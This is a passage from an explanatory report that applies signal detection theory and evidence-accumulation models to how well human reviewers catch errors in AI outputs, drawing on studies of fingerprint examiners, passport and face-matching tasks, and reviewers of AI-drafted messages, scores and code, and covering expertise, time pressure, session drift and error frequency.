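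| | Matches found (H) | Non-matches recognised (1 − F) | False matches (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 77% | 88% | 12% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Novices | 70% | 48% | 52% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

For the examiners, z(0.77) is 0.74 and z(0.12) is −1.17. Their difference gives a d' of 1.9, and −0.5 times their sum gives a c of 0.2. The same steps give the novices a d' of 0.5 and a c of −0.3. The examiners' higher d' means they discriminate better than the novices, and their higher c means they are more cautious.

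Under the bell-curve model, the examiners' greater caution accounts for between a third and a half of the gap in false matches, depending on whether the novices' criterion or d' is changed first, and better discrimination accounts for the rest. If the novices kept their own d' and adopted the examiners' criterion, their false matches would fall from 52% to 32%, half the distance to the examiners' 12%, but they would find only 51% of the true matches, down from 70%. If they instead kept their own criterion and gained the examiners' d', their false matches would fall to 25% and they would find 89% of the true matches. Adopting the examiners' criterion as well would then close the rest of the gap, about a third of the total.

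These figures probably understate what examiners can do at work, because the researchers picked very difficult pairs, limited the time and took away the examiners' usual tools.

The examiners' criterion doesn't carry over to AI review, because caution there can make a reviewer either more or less willing to report an error. A fingerprint examiner fears sending an innocent person to prison, so a cautious one is reluctant to report a match. In AI review, the signal is an error in the output. An engineer who fears letting a bug through will report an error on slight evidence and have a negative c, while a colleague who fears holding up a release will have a positive c. Experts seem to learn which mistake their profession punishes, and an employer should find out which mistake that is before hiring them as reviewers.

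### Telling look-alikes apart

The gap between experts and novices is widest on fingerprints that look alike but come from different people. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) used look-alikes from a search of a national database, which returned the closest wrong candidates. Examiners declared three false matches across 444 such pairs, a rate of 0.68%, while novices declared a match on 55% of the look-alikes. The examiners made no false matches on pairs that were not similar.

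In *Expertise in Fingerprint Identification*, Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy (2013) warn against calling 0.68% the error rate of fingerprint identification. The figure applies to the examiners and fingerprint pairs that were tested. In the test of 44 examiners, which used pairs picked for their difficulty, the rate was nearly 18 times higher.

In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) added visual noise to pairs of prints until fingerprint experts judged that too little detail remained to make an identification. When shown each pair for 60 seconds, 13 examiners still got 87% of the pairs right, compared with 72% for 30 students, even though the noise hid the small features that examiners say they compare, such as the points where a ridge splits. Examiners were about as accurate on look-alikes as on true matches, while the students did far worse on the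 look-alikes.

From results like these, the researchers conclude that examiners are skilled at telling look-alikes apart rather than at matching as such. But part of the pattern would appear even without that special skill. Someone who sees better and is also more cautious will improve mostly by raising fewer false alarms, because the caution cancels much of the gain in hits. This happened with the 44 examiners, who found only 7 percentage points more of the true matches than the novices did.

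The counterpart in AI review is a wrong output that looks much like a correct one, such as a dose that would be normal for a similar drug. If the parallel holds, experts add little on glaring errors, which most people can see, and a lot on plausible ones. A test full of glaring errors would then make expert reviewers seem not worth their cost.

### Caution comes before accuracy

A follow-up experiment by Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014), reported in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*, included trainee fingerprint examiners. New trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or worked for six months, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from look-alikes, only less willing to call two prints a match. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as qualified experts with an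 average of 17.5 years.

The experiment used real crime-scene prints, so the correct answers were less certain than in a laboratory test. It also compared different people at each stage of training, and some weaker trainees may have left before reaching 3.5 years. Still, the finding about new trainees suggests that counting only one kind of mistake after a short course can be misleading.

If a course taught the novices above (d' = 0.5, c = −0.3) only to be more careful, raising c to 0.5, their false matches would drop from 52% to 23%, but the share of true matches they found would also drop, from 70% to 40%. A trainer who counted only false matches would think the course had worked. A half-day course on AI mistakes could mislead its organisers in the opposite direction, by making reviewers more suspicious. They would catch more planted errors but also reject more sound work, which the organisers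 would miss if they counted only the errors caught.

Real improvement takes longer. Thompson and Tangen favour the explanation that experts judge a new case by its similarity to the many earlier cases they remember. Such learning depends on feedback and a reasonably regular environment, and people who review AI outputs often lack both. They rarely learn about errors that nobody caught, and the pattern of errors may change whenever the supplier replaces the model. Three and a half years of approving AI outputs may therefore teach a reviewer much less than the same time spent comparing fingerprints.

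Examiners' skill is also narrow. When Thompson and Tangen asked people to learn a set of prints and recognise them a few minutes later, examiners and novices both performed around chance. Examiners are also no better than novices at matching upside-down faces. But their skill does extend to closely related work. Examiners normally compare one finger with one finger, but in an experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person*, they were more accurate than novices at matching prints to people.

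The experts were also less confident, averaging about 2.4 on a six-point scale compared with 3.1 for the novices. Choosing reviewers by how confident they sounded would therefore have favored the novices.

### Experts checking AI output

Physicians can be poor at catching errors in messages to patients, despite their medical expertise. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages, some with planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and roughly the same share of the omissions.

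Fox and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so these figures have two very different readings. A physician who catches 30% of the errors and objects to 2% of the sound drafts has a d' of 1.5 and a c of 1.3. She can tell flawed drafts from sound ones fairly well but needs very strong evidence before she objects. A physician who catches 30% of the errors but objects to 20% of the sound drafts has a d' of 0.3, which means he can hardly tell flawed drafts from sound ones.

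In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them did better, finding about half of the omissions. The materials differed, so the source document may not be the reason.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, does report false alarms. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores such videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 raters with a degree and teaching experience, who first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, the raters saw each AI score with its reasoning and marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

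The raters agreed less with the 26 planted errors that the researchers kept for analysis than with the 80 AI scores that were about right, and the AUC was 0.77. If a mark of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, they caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d' of 1.1 and a c of 0.7, so the raters had some ability to spot a bad score but tended to accept the AI's scores. With the same d' and a neutral cut-off, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also rejected about 29% of the correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

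After marking their agreement, the raters could revise their own scores, but they changed only 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it, but raters who have already given a score should usually keep it when the AI then shows a wrong one. A low revision rate on the planted errors is therefore not a sign of failure. The rate is more informative for the correct AI scores, where a revision could have helped. On unaltered outputs, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, although part of that may come from scoring the same videos a second time.

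The study is weaker evidence about expertise than its use of the word "experts" suggests. It had no comparison group without teaching experience for the planted errors. The researchers also left out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, where subject knowledge should matter most. And the raters faced no consequences for disagreeing with the AI, whereas a reviewer whose objection delays a product launch may set a different cut-off for objecting.

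Few reviewers could be better qualified than those in Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each asked an AI system 12 questions about three papers they had written themselves. They then read the answers and commented aloud. All ten noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight complained that its answers were wordy. Only one noticed invented citation details, and only by chance, because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong.

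The researchers then gave the scientists a list of questions about particular kinds of error. Using it, eight of the ten found false citation details, according to the paper's table of errors (five of them are named in its text). The list added nothing for misinterpreted papers, because all ten had already found some.

These scientists presumably knew enough to recognise a false reference in an answer about their own work, but they hadn't looked for one. The list prompted them to look, but they were also reading the same answers a second time and might have found some errors without it. The researchers didn't count false alarms, so the list may have made the scientists more suspicious as well as more thorough.

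### Three kinds of expertise

An "expert reviewer" can be someone who knows the subject, knows how AI systems fail, or is skilled at checking. A person can have any of these kinds of expertise without the others.

Some errors can be caught only by readers who know the subject. One of the NASA scientists asked what a diffractive optic is. The system's answer was that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These processes are all real and the answer sounds competent, but it leaves out diffraction, which is how the device works. In another case, the system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and gave a consistent explanation based on that mistake.

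The EduPanel raters had the same limit. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed DNA copying in prophase I, when it happens earlier, in interphase. The AI judge found the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, so a rater with teaching experience in one subject could be a novice in another.

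Someone who knows how AI systems fail will look for different problems than a subject expert will. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up their list of error types, two scientists and a language-model specialist labelled the problems in 68 answers. They produced 49 different labels, of which 20 were used by both the scientists and the specialist, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the specialist. One answer described how a microphone array was tested but left out the main test. The scientist saw that the order of events was wrong, while the specialist noted only that information was missing. The specialist paid more attention than the scientists to whether the system could extract information and handle different formats.

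The labels describe types of error rather than errors caught, and the specialist had the scientists' written feedback while working, so this did not test detection. The result does suggest that two reviewers with different backgrounds would overlap less in the errors they notice than two with the same background.

Knowledge of AI matters most when an answer hides the system's own failure. In one case, the system was asked what type of microphone a paper had developed and replied that the paper did not state this explicitly, although explaining it was the whole purpose of the paper. A reviewer who knows that the system first retrieves passages and then writes an answer from them will suspect that it failed to retrieve the right passage and will search the paper, while other reviewers may take the reply as a fact about the paper. Martin-Boyle and colleagues left such failures off the scientists'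 list of questions because recognising them requires knowledge of language models.

Knowledge of how an AI system fails goes out of date faster than knowledge of physics. The system in the study ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from 2023, and it cited page numbers and tables that did not exist. A reviewer who learned from that model to look for a citation of table 19 in a paper with four tables may be looking for the wrong kind of error in a newer model's answers. The knowledge may also change only the reviewer's criterion. Someone who has heard that AI systems invent references may distrust every reference and reject the real ones along with the false ones. Sensitivity improves only if the reviewer looks the references up.

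Skill at checking includes looking things up, forming one's own view before reading the AI's (as the EduPanel raters had to), and going through an output claim by claim instead of judging the whole at once. It also includes judging correctness, relevance and consistency separately, because a reviewer who asks only whether an answer is good can approve one that is relevant and well organised but false. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds and found that they often failed to separate these three qualities. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency. This evidence is largely qualitative.

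An organisation can find out which kind of expertise a reviewer lacks by planting errors in a test, then asking the reviewer about the fact behind each missed error without showing the output. If a doctor approved a message with the wrong dose but gives the right dose when asked, more medical training won't help, though a routine for checking doses might. If she gives the wrong dose, she lacks the subject knowledge. If she could not have recognised an error without knowing how the system works, she probably needs training on AI failures.

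To measure what each kind of expertise contributes, researchers would have to give the same set of sound and bad outputs to people who have it and people who don't, as the fingerprint researchers did. Neither the EduPanel study nor the NASA study did this. It's reasonable to think that experts are better than laypeople at seeing errors in AI output, but the size of their advantage is unknown and can't be inferred from fingerprint scores.

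### When the job title misleads

All of this assumes that experts can be identified in advance, usually by their job. Passport officers, who compare faces with photographs for a living, are a well-known counterexample. In 2014, the psychologist David White and colleagues reported that Australian passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no more accurately than students did. Some officers were very good at it, but length of service did not explain why.

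Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, clearly outperform novices at their own task, so experience can produce skill. Feedback may be one reason for the difference. Passport officers seldom find out that they accepted an impostor, whereas fingerprint trainees can practise on pairs with known answers. A person who reviews AI outputs and never learns which of the approved ones were wrong is in much the same position as the passport officer.

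Even in a profession that is skilled on average, individuals differ in how well they detect errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words in reports. The best caught 92% of the omissions and the worst 42%. These figures don't count false alarms, so some of the spread may come from how readily each radiologist flagged a problem. In another test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an error. One was right 81% of the time and the other 69%.

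A job title is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. EduPanel raters who didn't know the biology could not have judged the meiosis video well, however careful they were. But a shared title doesn't help an employer choose between two qualified doctors, and the fingerprint results suggest that even a large difference in seniority, 3.5 years against 17.5, may not show which of them is the better reviewer. A test with known answers would show this if it included both sound and bad outputs of the kind they will review.

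## What time limits and long sessions change

The tester chooses the time limit in a proficiency test, but at work the length of the queue sets the pace, and a reviewer may be on the hundredth output of the day. People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster, a trade-off that Heitz (2014) traces from insects to primates in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*. Reviewers could make these extra mistakes because their sensitivity falls, their criterion shifts or both, and only lower sensitivity clearly calls for more time.

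### How evidence builds up

Detection theory, as described so far, assumes that a reviewer's suspicion forms all at once. Accumulation models describe how it changes as the reviewer reads. Each passage adds a little evidence for rejecting or approving the output, and some of that evidence is misleading. The reviewer rejects the output when the running total reaches an upper bound and approves it when the total reaches a lower one.

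The best-known version is the diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff developed for quick choices between two answers. Its drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the right answer. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* describes this rate as depending on the perceiver's sensitivity and the strength of the stimulus, so it should be higher for experts and for glaring errors. The distance between the bounds is how much evidence the reviewer wants before deciding. *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* describes the starting point as reflecting a preference for one answer before any evidence arrives. A reviewer who expects most outputs to be fine starts closer to "approve".

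Suppose the evidence drifts by v per minute, upwards for bad outputs and downwards for sound ones, and its random variation adds a variance of 1 per minute. After t minutes, the average total is vt for bad outputs and −vt for sound ones, with a standard deviation of √t. These totals form the two bell curves of detection theory, and the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is

d' = 2vt/√t = 2v√t

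If v is 0.5, d' is 1 after one minute, 2 after four minutes and 3 after nine, so each additional unit of d' takes longer than the last.

In this simple version d' has no upper limit, which is unrealistic because an output contains only so much evidence. Researchers who measure how d' grows with time therefore often fit a curve that levels off. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the usual formula:

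d'(t) = λ(1 − e^−β(t − δ))

Here λ is the ceiling on d', β is the rate at which d' approaches it, and δ is the delay before d' rises above zero. With a ceiling of 2.5, a rate of 0.5 per minute and a delay of one minute, d' is 1.0 at two minutes, 1.9 at four, 2.4 at eight and 2.5 at sixteen. Sensitivity nearly doubles between two and four minutes but hardly changes between eight and sixteen.

### What a deadline does

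A reviewer who knows time is short can settle for less evidence, which in the model means moving the bounds closer together. The reviewer then answers faster but makes more errors, as *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains. If the bounds are at a and −a and the reviewer starts midway between them, the share of correct decisions is 1/(1 + e^−2av).

The table gives the model's results for four invented reviewers with the same drift rate, v = 0.5. The unhurried reviewers have bounds at 2 and −2, and the hurried reviewers have bounds at 1 and −1. "Leaning" reviewers start 0.5 below the midpoint, towards "approve". The times assume equal numbers of bad and sound outputs.

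| | Average minutes | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, neutral | 3.0 | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Hurried, neutral | 0.9 | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unhurried, leaning | 2.9 | 79% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Hurried, leaning | 0.7 | 46% | 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Time pressure halves d' for both kinds of reviewer. The neutral reviewer's criterion stays at 0, but the reviewer who leans toward approving becomes more reluctant to reject, even though her starting point hasn't moved. The "approve" bound is now so close to that starting point that a little misleading evidence is enough to reach it. Her misses rise from 21% to 54%, while her false alarms rise only from 6% to 10%.

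A deadline can also arrive before the evidence reaches either bound, and the outcome then depends on whether unfinished outputs are approved or rejected. Suppose the unhurried, neutral reviewer runs out of time on half of her outputs but judges the other half as well as before. If the unfinished outputs are approved, she rejects 44% of the bad outputs and 6% of the sound ones, for a d' of 1.4 and a c of 0.85. If they are rejected, her d' is again 1.4 but her c is −0.85.

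People can avoid running out of time by gradually lowering the amount of evidence they require before deciding as the deadline approaches. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that this earns the most reward when late answers earn nothing, although the slowest decisions are then based on the least evidence. People should start lowering the requirement earlier if the deadline is short or they are unsure exactly when it falls.

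People with a deadline answer well before it. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without a deadline, they took a median of 1.19 seconds and were right 86.8% of the time. With a deadline of 1.4 seconds and a heavy penalty for missing it, the median fell to 0.70 seconds and accuracy fell to 77.8%.

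Reviewing a contract or a code change takes far longer than judging moving dots and involves many small decisions, so the model's numbers don't apply to either kind of review. The model's predictions about d' and c are still useful, and researchers have tested them on a task closer to review.

### Matching faces against the clock

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, designed a task that resembles passport control. In their first experiment, 80 students looked at 200 pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person. One photograph was a good portrait and the other came from a student ID card and was at least three months older. In 15 of the pairs, the photographs showed different people, as when an impostor uses a stolen passport. These mismatches are the signal here, so a hit means spotting one and a positive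 c means being reluctant to report one. (In the paper, the criterion has the opposite sign.)

The students worked through five blocks of 40 pairs, with a target of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. The target was an average, so they could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later, and a gauge on the screen showed whether they were on schedule. Some students went from 10 seconds down to 2, and others went from 2 up to 10. The researchers could therefore sort the answers either by time target or by how far into the session they came.

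d' was lower with time targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with a target of 10 seconds. The target had no statistically significant effect on the criterion (p = 0.09), though the students leaned towards answering "same person" at every target except 10 seconds.

In the second experiment, 60 other students had targets of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds, and prompts such as "go faster!" if they fell behind. This time both measures changed between 6 and 4 seconds, as d' fell and the criterion shifted towards "same person". The students showed no leaning at 8 or 6 seconds but a clear one at 4 and 2, where they spotted only 54% of the mismatches. Their accuracy on genuine pairs did not change. The hurried, leaning reviewer in the model makes similar mistakes, since most of the added errors are misses. The two experiments may differ less than they seem, because the first showed a leaning in the same direction.

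Time pressure had a fairly small effect overall. The 4-second target raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points compared with 10 seconds in the first experiment, and by about 5 points compared with 6 seconds in the second. One reason may be that the students didn't use much of the extra time. With 8 seconds available, they took about 3 on average. Fysh and Bindemann suggest that the students may have lacked motivation or underestimated how hard it is to match unfamiliar faces.

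### Approving more as the session goes on

Sorting the answers by position in the session gave a different result. The d' and c values below are calculated from the average percentages that Fysh and Bindemann report.

| | Mismatches spotted (H) | Genuine pairs rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first block | 74% | 34% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Experiment 1, last block | 53% | 19% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
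| Experiment 2, first block | 63% | 33% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experiment 2, last block | 54% | 24% | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The students could tell mismatches from genuine pairs about as well at the end as at the beginning, but they had become more willing to approve pairs. In the first experiment, the share of mismatches they spotted fell by 21 points over only 200 pairs, or roughly ten minutes of looking at about three seconds a pair. Time pressure caused a much smaller drop.

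The students' percentage of correct answers rose from about 67% in the first block to 79% in the last, which could be mistaken for improvement. Only 3 in every 40 pairs were mismatches, and the percentage rose because the students approved more of the genuine pairs.

The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the criterion moved. Each student saw only three or four mismatches per block, so each student's d' is very imprecise, and the study could have missed a small decline in sensitivity.

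The rarity of mismatches can't fully explain the drift. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) report a similar experiment in which half of the pairs were mismatches. Students still leaned towards "same person" in the last block, whether they ended with a 2-second or a 10-second target. Fysh and Bindemann also cite a study in which people got worse at spotting impostors over a long session despite regular rest breaks. They say the cause remains unclear.

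Not every long task shows this drift. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared two documents and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the document from the control condition 45.9% of the time early in the session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end. But a judge who must pick one of two documents cannot drift towards approving both, so this kind of test would not reveal a change in criterion. The judges' choices were also close to an even split throughout, so they had little sensitivity to lose.

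A manager can look for the drift in AI review by tracking a reviewer's rejection rate, without knowing which outputs are bad. If outputs arrive in random order, the rate should stay about the same through the day. In the first face-matching experiment, the share of pairs rejected fell from about 37% in the first block to 22% in the last. When most outputs are sound, a fall in d' alone would raise the rejection rate, because the reviewer would mistakenly reject more sound outputs. A falling rate therefore points to a higher criterion, which more time per output would not address.

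### Two seconds or sixty

Time limits might also affect experts and novices differently. Thompson and Tangen tested this in the last of their four fingerprint experiments. They showed pairs of prints to 20 examiners with an average of 14 years' experience and 20 students with none. Each person judged 36 pairs, split equally among matches, look-alikes from different people and unrelated prints. Half the pairs stayed on screen for 2 seconds and half for 60.

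The examiners were right on 86.7% of the pairs and the students on 64.3%. Having 60 seconds instead of 2 raised the examiners' accuracy by 19.5 points and the students' by 6.8. These averages imply that accuracy rose from about 77% to 96% for the examiners and from about 61% to 68% for the students, so examiners with 2 seconds did better than students with 60. Most of the examiners had disliked the experiment because they thought they could not match prints accurately in so little time.

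Thompson and Tangen take examiners' accurate matching after 2 seconds as evidence that examiners work partly by intuition, drawing on remembered cases, because 2 seconds is too short to compare ridge endings one by one. Examiners improved with the longer viewing time, which suggests that slow comparison also contributes. Slow comparison seems to be a skill too, because the students gained much less from the same extra 58 seconds. In the accumulation model, examiners have a higher drift rate, so they gather more evidence each second.

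The researchers report these results as percent correct rather than d', and two thirds of the pairs were non-matches, so someone who always answered "different" would have scored 67%. The paper also reports p < 0.001 for the difference between the two gains, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence that examiners benefit more from time is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are better at either duration.

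Other studies support the distinction between fast and slow skill. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, fingerprint examiners beat novices even when they had only 400 milliseconds to look. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, people with exceptional natural ability to recognise faces were more accurate than students after only 2 seconds. Forensic face examiners, who compare faces feature by feature, had an advantage only when they had enough time.

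If reviewers of AI output differ in the same way, a tight time limit will hurt some reviewers' performance more than others'. A pharmacist who can spot a wrong dose at a glance will still spot it in a hurry. A colleague whose strength is looking up every reference may do no better under that limit than someone without that skill.

### Advice under time pressure

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathologists and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

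The countdown made little measurable difference to accuracy. When participants saw the AI's estimate, their average error was 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Across both rounds, the main effect of time pressure was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), although a separate one-tailed test on the unaided round showed that errors rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points with the countdown.

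The researchers also counted how often participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. Participants made this switch in 19 of 280 judgements without the countdown and the same number with it. In these cases, the average error was 19 points without time pressure and 28 with it, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. That comparison is only descriptive, though, and rests on 19 cases per condition, with errors that varied widely within each.

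Participants relied significantly more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Erratic second estimates may explain part of the rise, since people seldom give the same estimate twice and a countdown could make them less consistent. No group judged the images twice without AI, so the study can't separate this effect from greater reliance on the AI.

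The timing of advice also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In the second experiment, some of the 316 participants worked for 20 minutes without a timer and others with timers that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

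| | Bad advice followed | Seconds per puzzle | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| Advice first, timer | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timer | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

The share of bad advice that participants followed is a miss rate. Without a timer, it didn't differ significantly between people who saw the advice first and people who answered first. With a timer, those who saw the advice first followed significantly more of the bad advice, but they were also faster and scored about the same. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected good advice, so it's unclear whether the timer lowered their sensitivity, raised their criterion or did both.

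A likely explanation is that people start from whatever they see first and need time to move away from it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people given more time were more likely to move far enough from incorrect AI predictions. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study that shortened only the time people had to revise their own first answer, which usually made them rely on the AI less. Time pressure therefore seems to keep people closer to whichever came first, the AI's advice or their own answer.

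In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, having to answer before seeing the advice helped only the participants who tended to follow bad advice. They scored about 70% when they answered first and about 55% when they saw the advice first. The other participants scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

Removing a time limit may not undo its effects. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked under a timer, they stayed fast in later blocks without one. Practice could explain some of that speed, but a team that rushes through a backlog may keep rushing afterwards.

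Teams under a deadline may also put off checking. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. Two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting" the results. The pilot had no group with more time, so it can't show that the deadline caused this.

### Checks that could not have found the defect

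A reviewer can also spend plenty of time and learn nothing about the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

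Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 reviews (39%). In 65 reviews, they went beyond running the automatic checks, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect. In 23, they took only a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 reviews, and in five of those they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

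In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Repeatedly testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but one test of a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is weak evidence for giving reviewers more time, because the researchers measured review time but didn't control it, and participants who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it. The individual tasks also show no sign that longer reviews catch more defects.

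| Task | Average minutes | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Merging tags | 10.1 | 50% |
| Merging class times | 8.7 | 8% |
| Equipment status | 7.9 | 33% |
| Attendance lists | 7.3 | 25% |
| Waiting list | 6.4 | 45% |
| Billing | 6.1 | 75% |

Participants spent longer on the class-times code than on the billing code but caught far fewer defects in it. The class-times code merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Participants would notice this only by testing that case or reading the comparison in the code closely.

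After three tasks, the participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They went beyond the automatic checks in about 91% of reviews in both halves, but in the second half their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results correctly more often. Some of the gain may come from practice with the task.

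The effect of a warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a hint at most, but it would fit a criterion that rises again after a single good output.

Participants could not rely on their confidence to decide when to keep looking. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study measured success by hit rate, which does not show how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

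### When more time helps

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking an AI draft as a search. If the draft contains a defect that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^−V/κ

With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds the defect 63% of the time in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. The formula comes from the theory of searching for objects, and Lijo has not tested it on human reviewers. It assumes that every reviewer is searching in a way that could succeed. If only half of them choose a suitable check, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, the detection rate levels off at about 50% and is 48% at 15 minutes instead of 95%. Extra time could raise that limit only if reviewers used it to think of a better check.

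The formula also leaves out false alarms, even though reviewers who spend longer on a sound output have more chances to object to something harmless.

More time is therefore most likely to help reviewers who run out of it before they finish and who know how to use the extra minutes. The fingerprint examiners who had 2 seconds met both conditions, but the students who matched faces in 3 seconds when they had 8 did not, nor did the programmers who kept rerunning the supplied example. A list of cases to test would probably help those programmers more than a longer deadline. More time can also help a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer first and needs to work out an independent one. The section on persuasive and deceptive outputs describes an experiment that gave evaluators 3 or 10 minutes, and the section on organising review covers how many outputs a reviewer can handle.

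No published study appears to have varied both reviewers' expertise and their time limit while measuring whether they catch errors in AI output. The closest is *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), which gave 20 professionals with different levels of data-science expertise 30 minutes to complete a task with an AI agent. The task was originally given to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. It involved predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. The agent tended to invent the missing records from the same data it then used to make predictions, which produced impressive but meaningless accuracy.

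Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Two of the experts and none of the novices recognised the circularity in their own model. The experts understood their models better on average but finished less of the work, partly because they spent time exploring the data and questioning the agent. Still, three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them handed the whole task to the agent and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

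Everyone had the same 30 minutes, so the study can't show whether the experts would have caught more with an hour, or whether the novices would have caught anything. The fingerprint results suggest that experts would gain more from extra time. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work on people's output with AI, where the gap between skilled and unskilled workers similarly narrowed under tight limits and widened with unlimited time. If error detection follows the same pattern, an employer who gives expert reviewers two minutes per output loses much of what their expertise could add.

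## How the frequency of errors changes detection

As AI systems improve, their reviewers see bad outputs less often. A reviewer should then want more evidence before rejecting an output, and in experiments people do become more reluctant to report rare things. A reviewer who expects few errors may also spend less effort looking for them.

### The best criterion

Detection theory gives an exact answer to where a reviewer should put the cut-off. It starts from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often bad outputs arouse a given degree of suspicion than sound ones do. At the cut-off, this ratio is the β defined in the first section. If p is the base rate, the odds that an output is bad are

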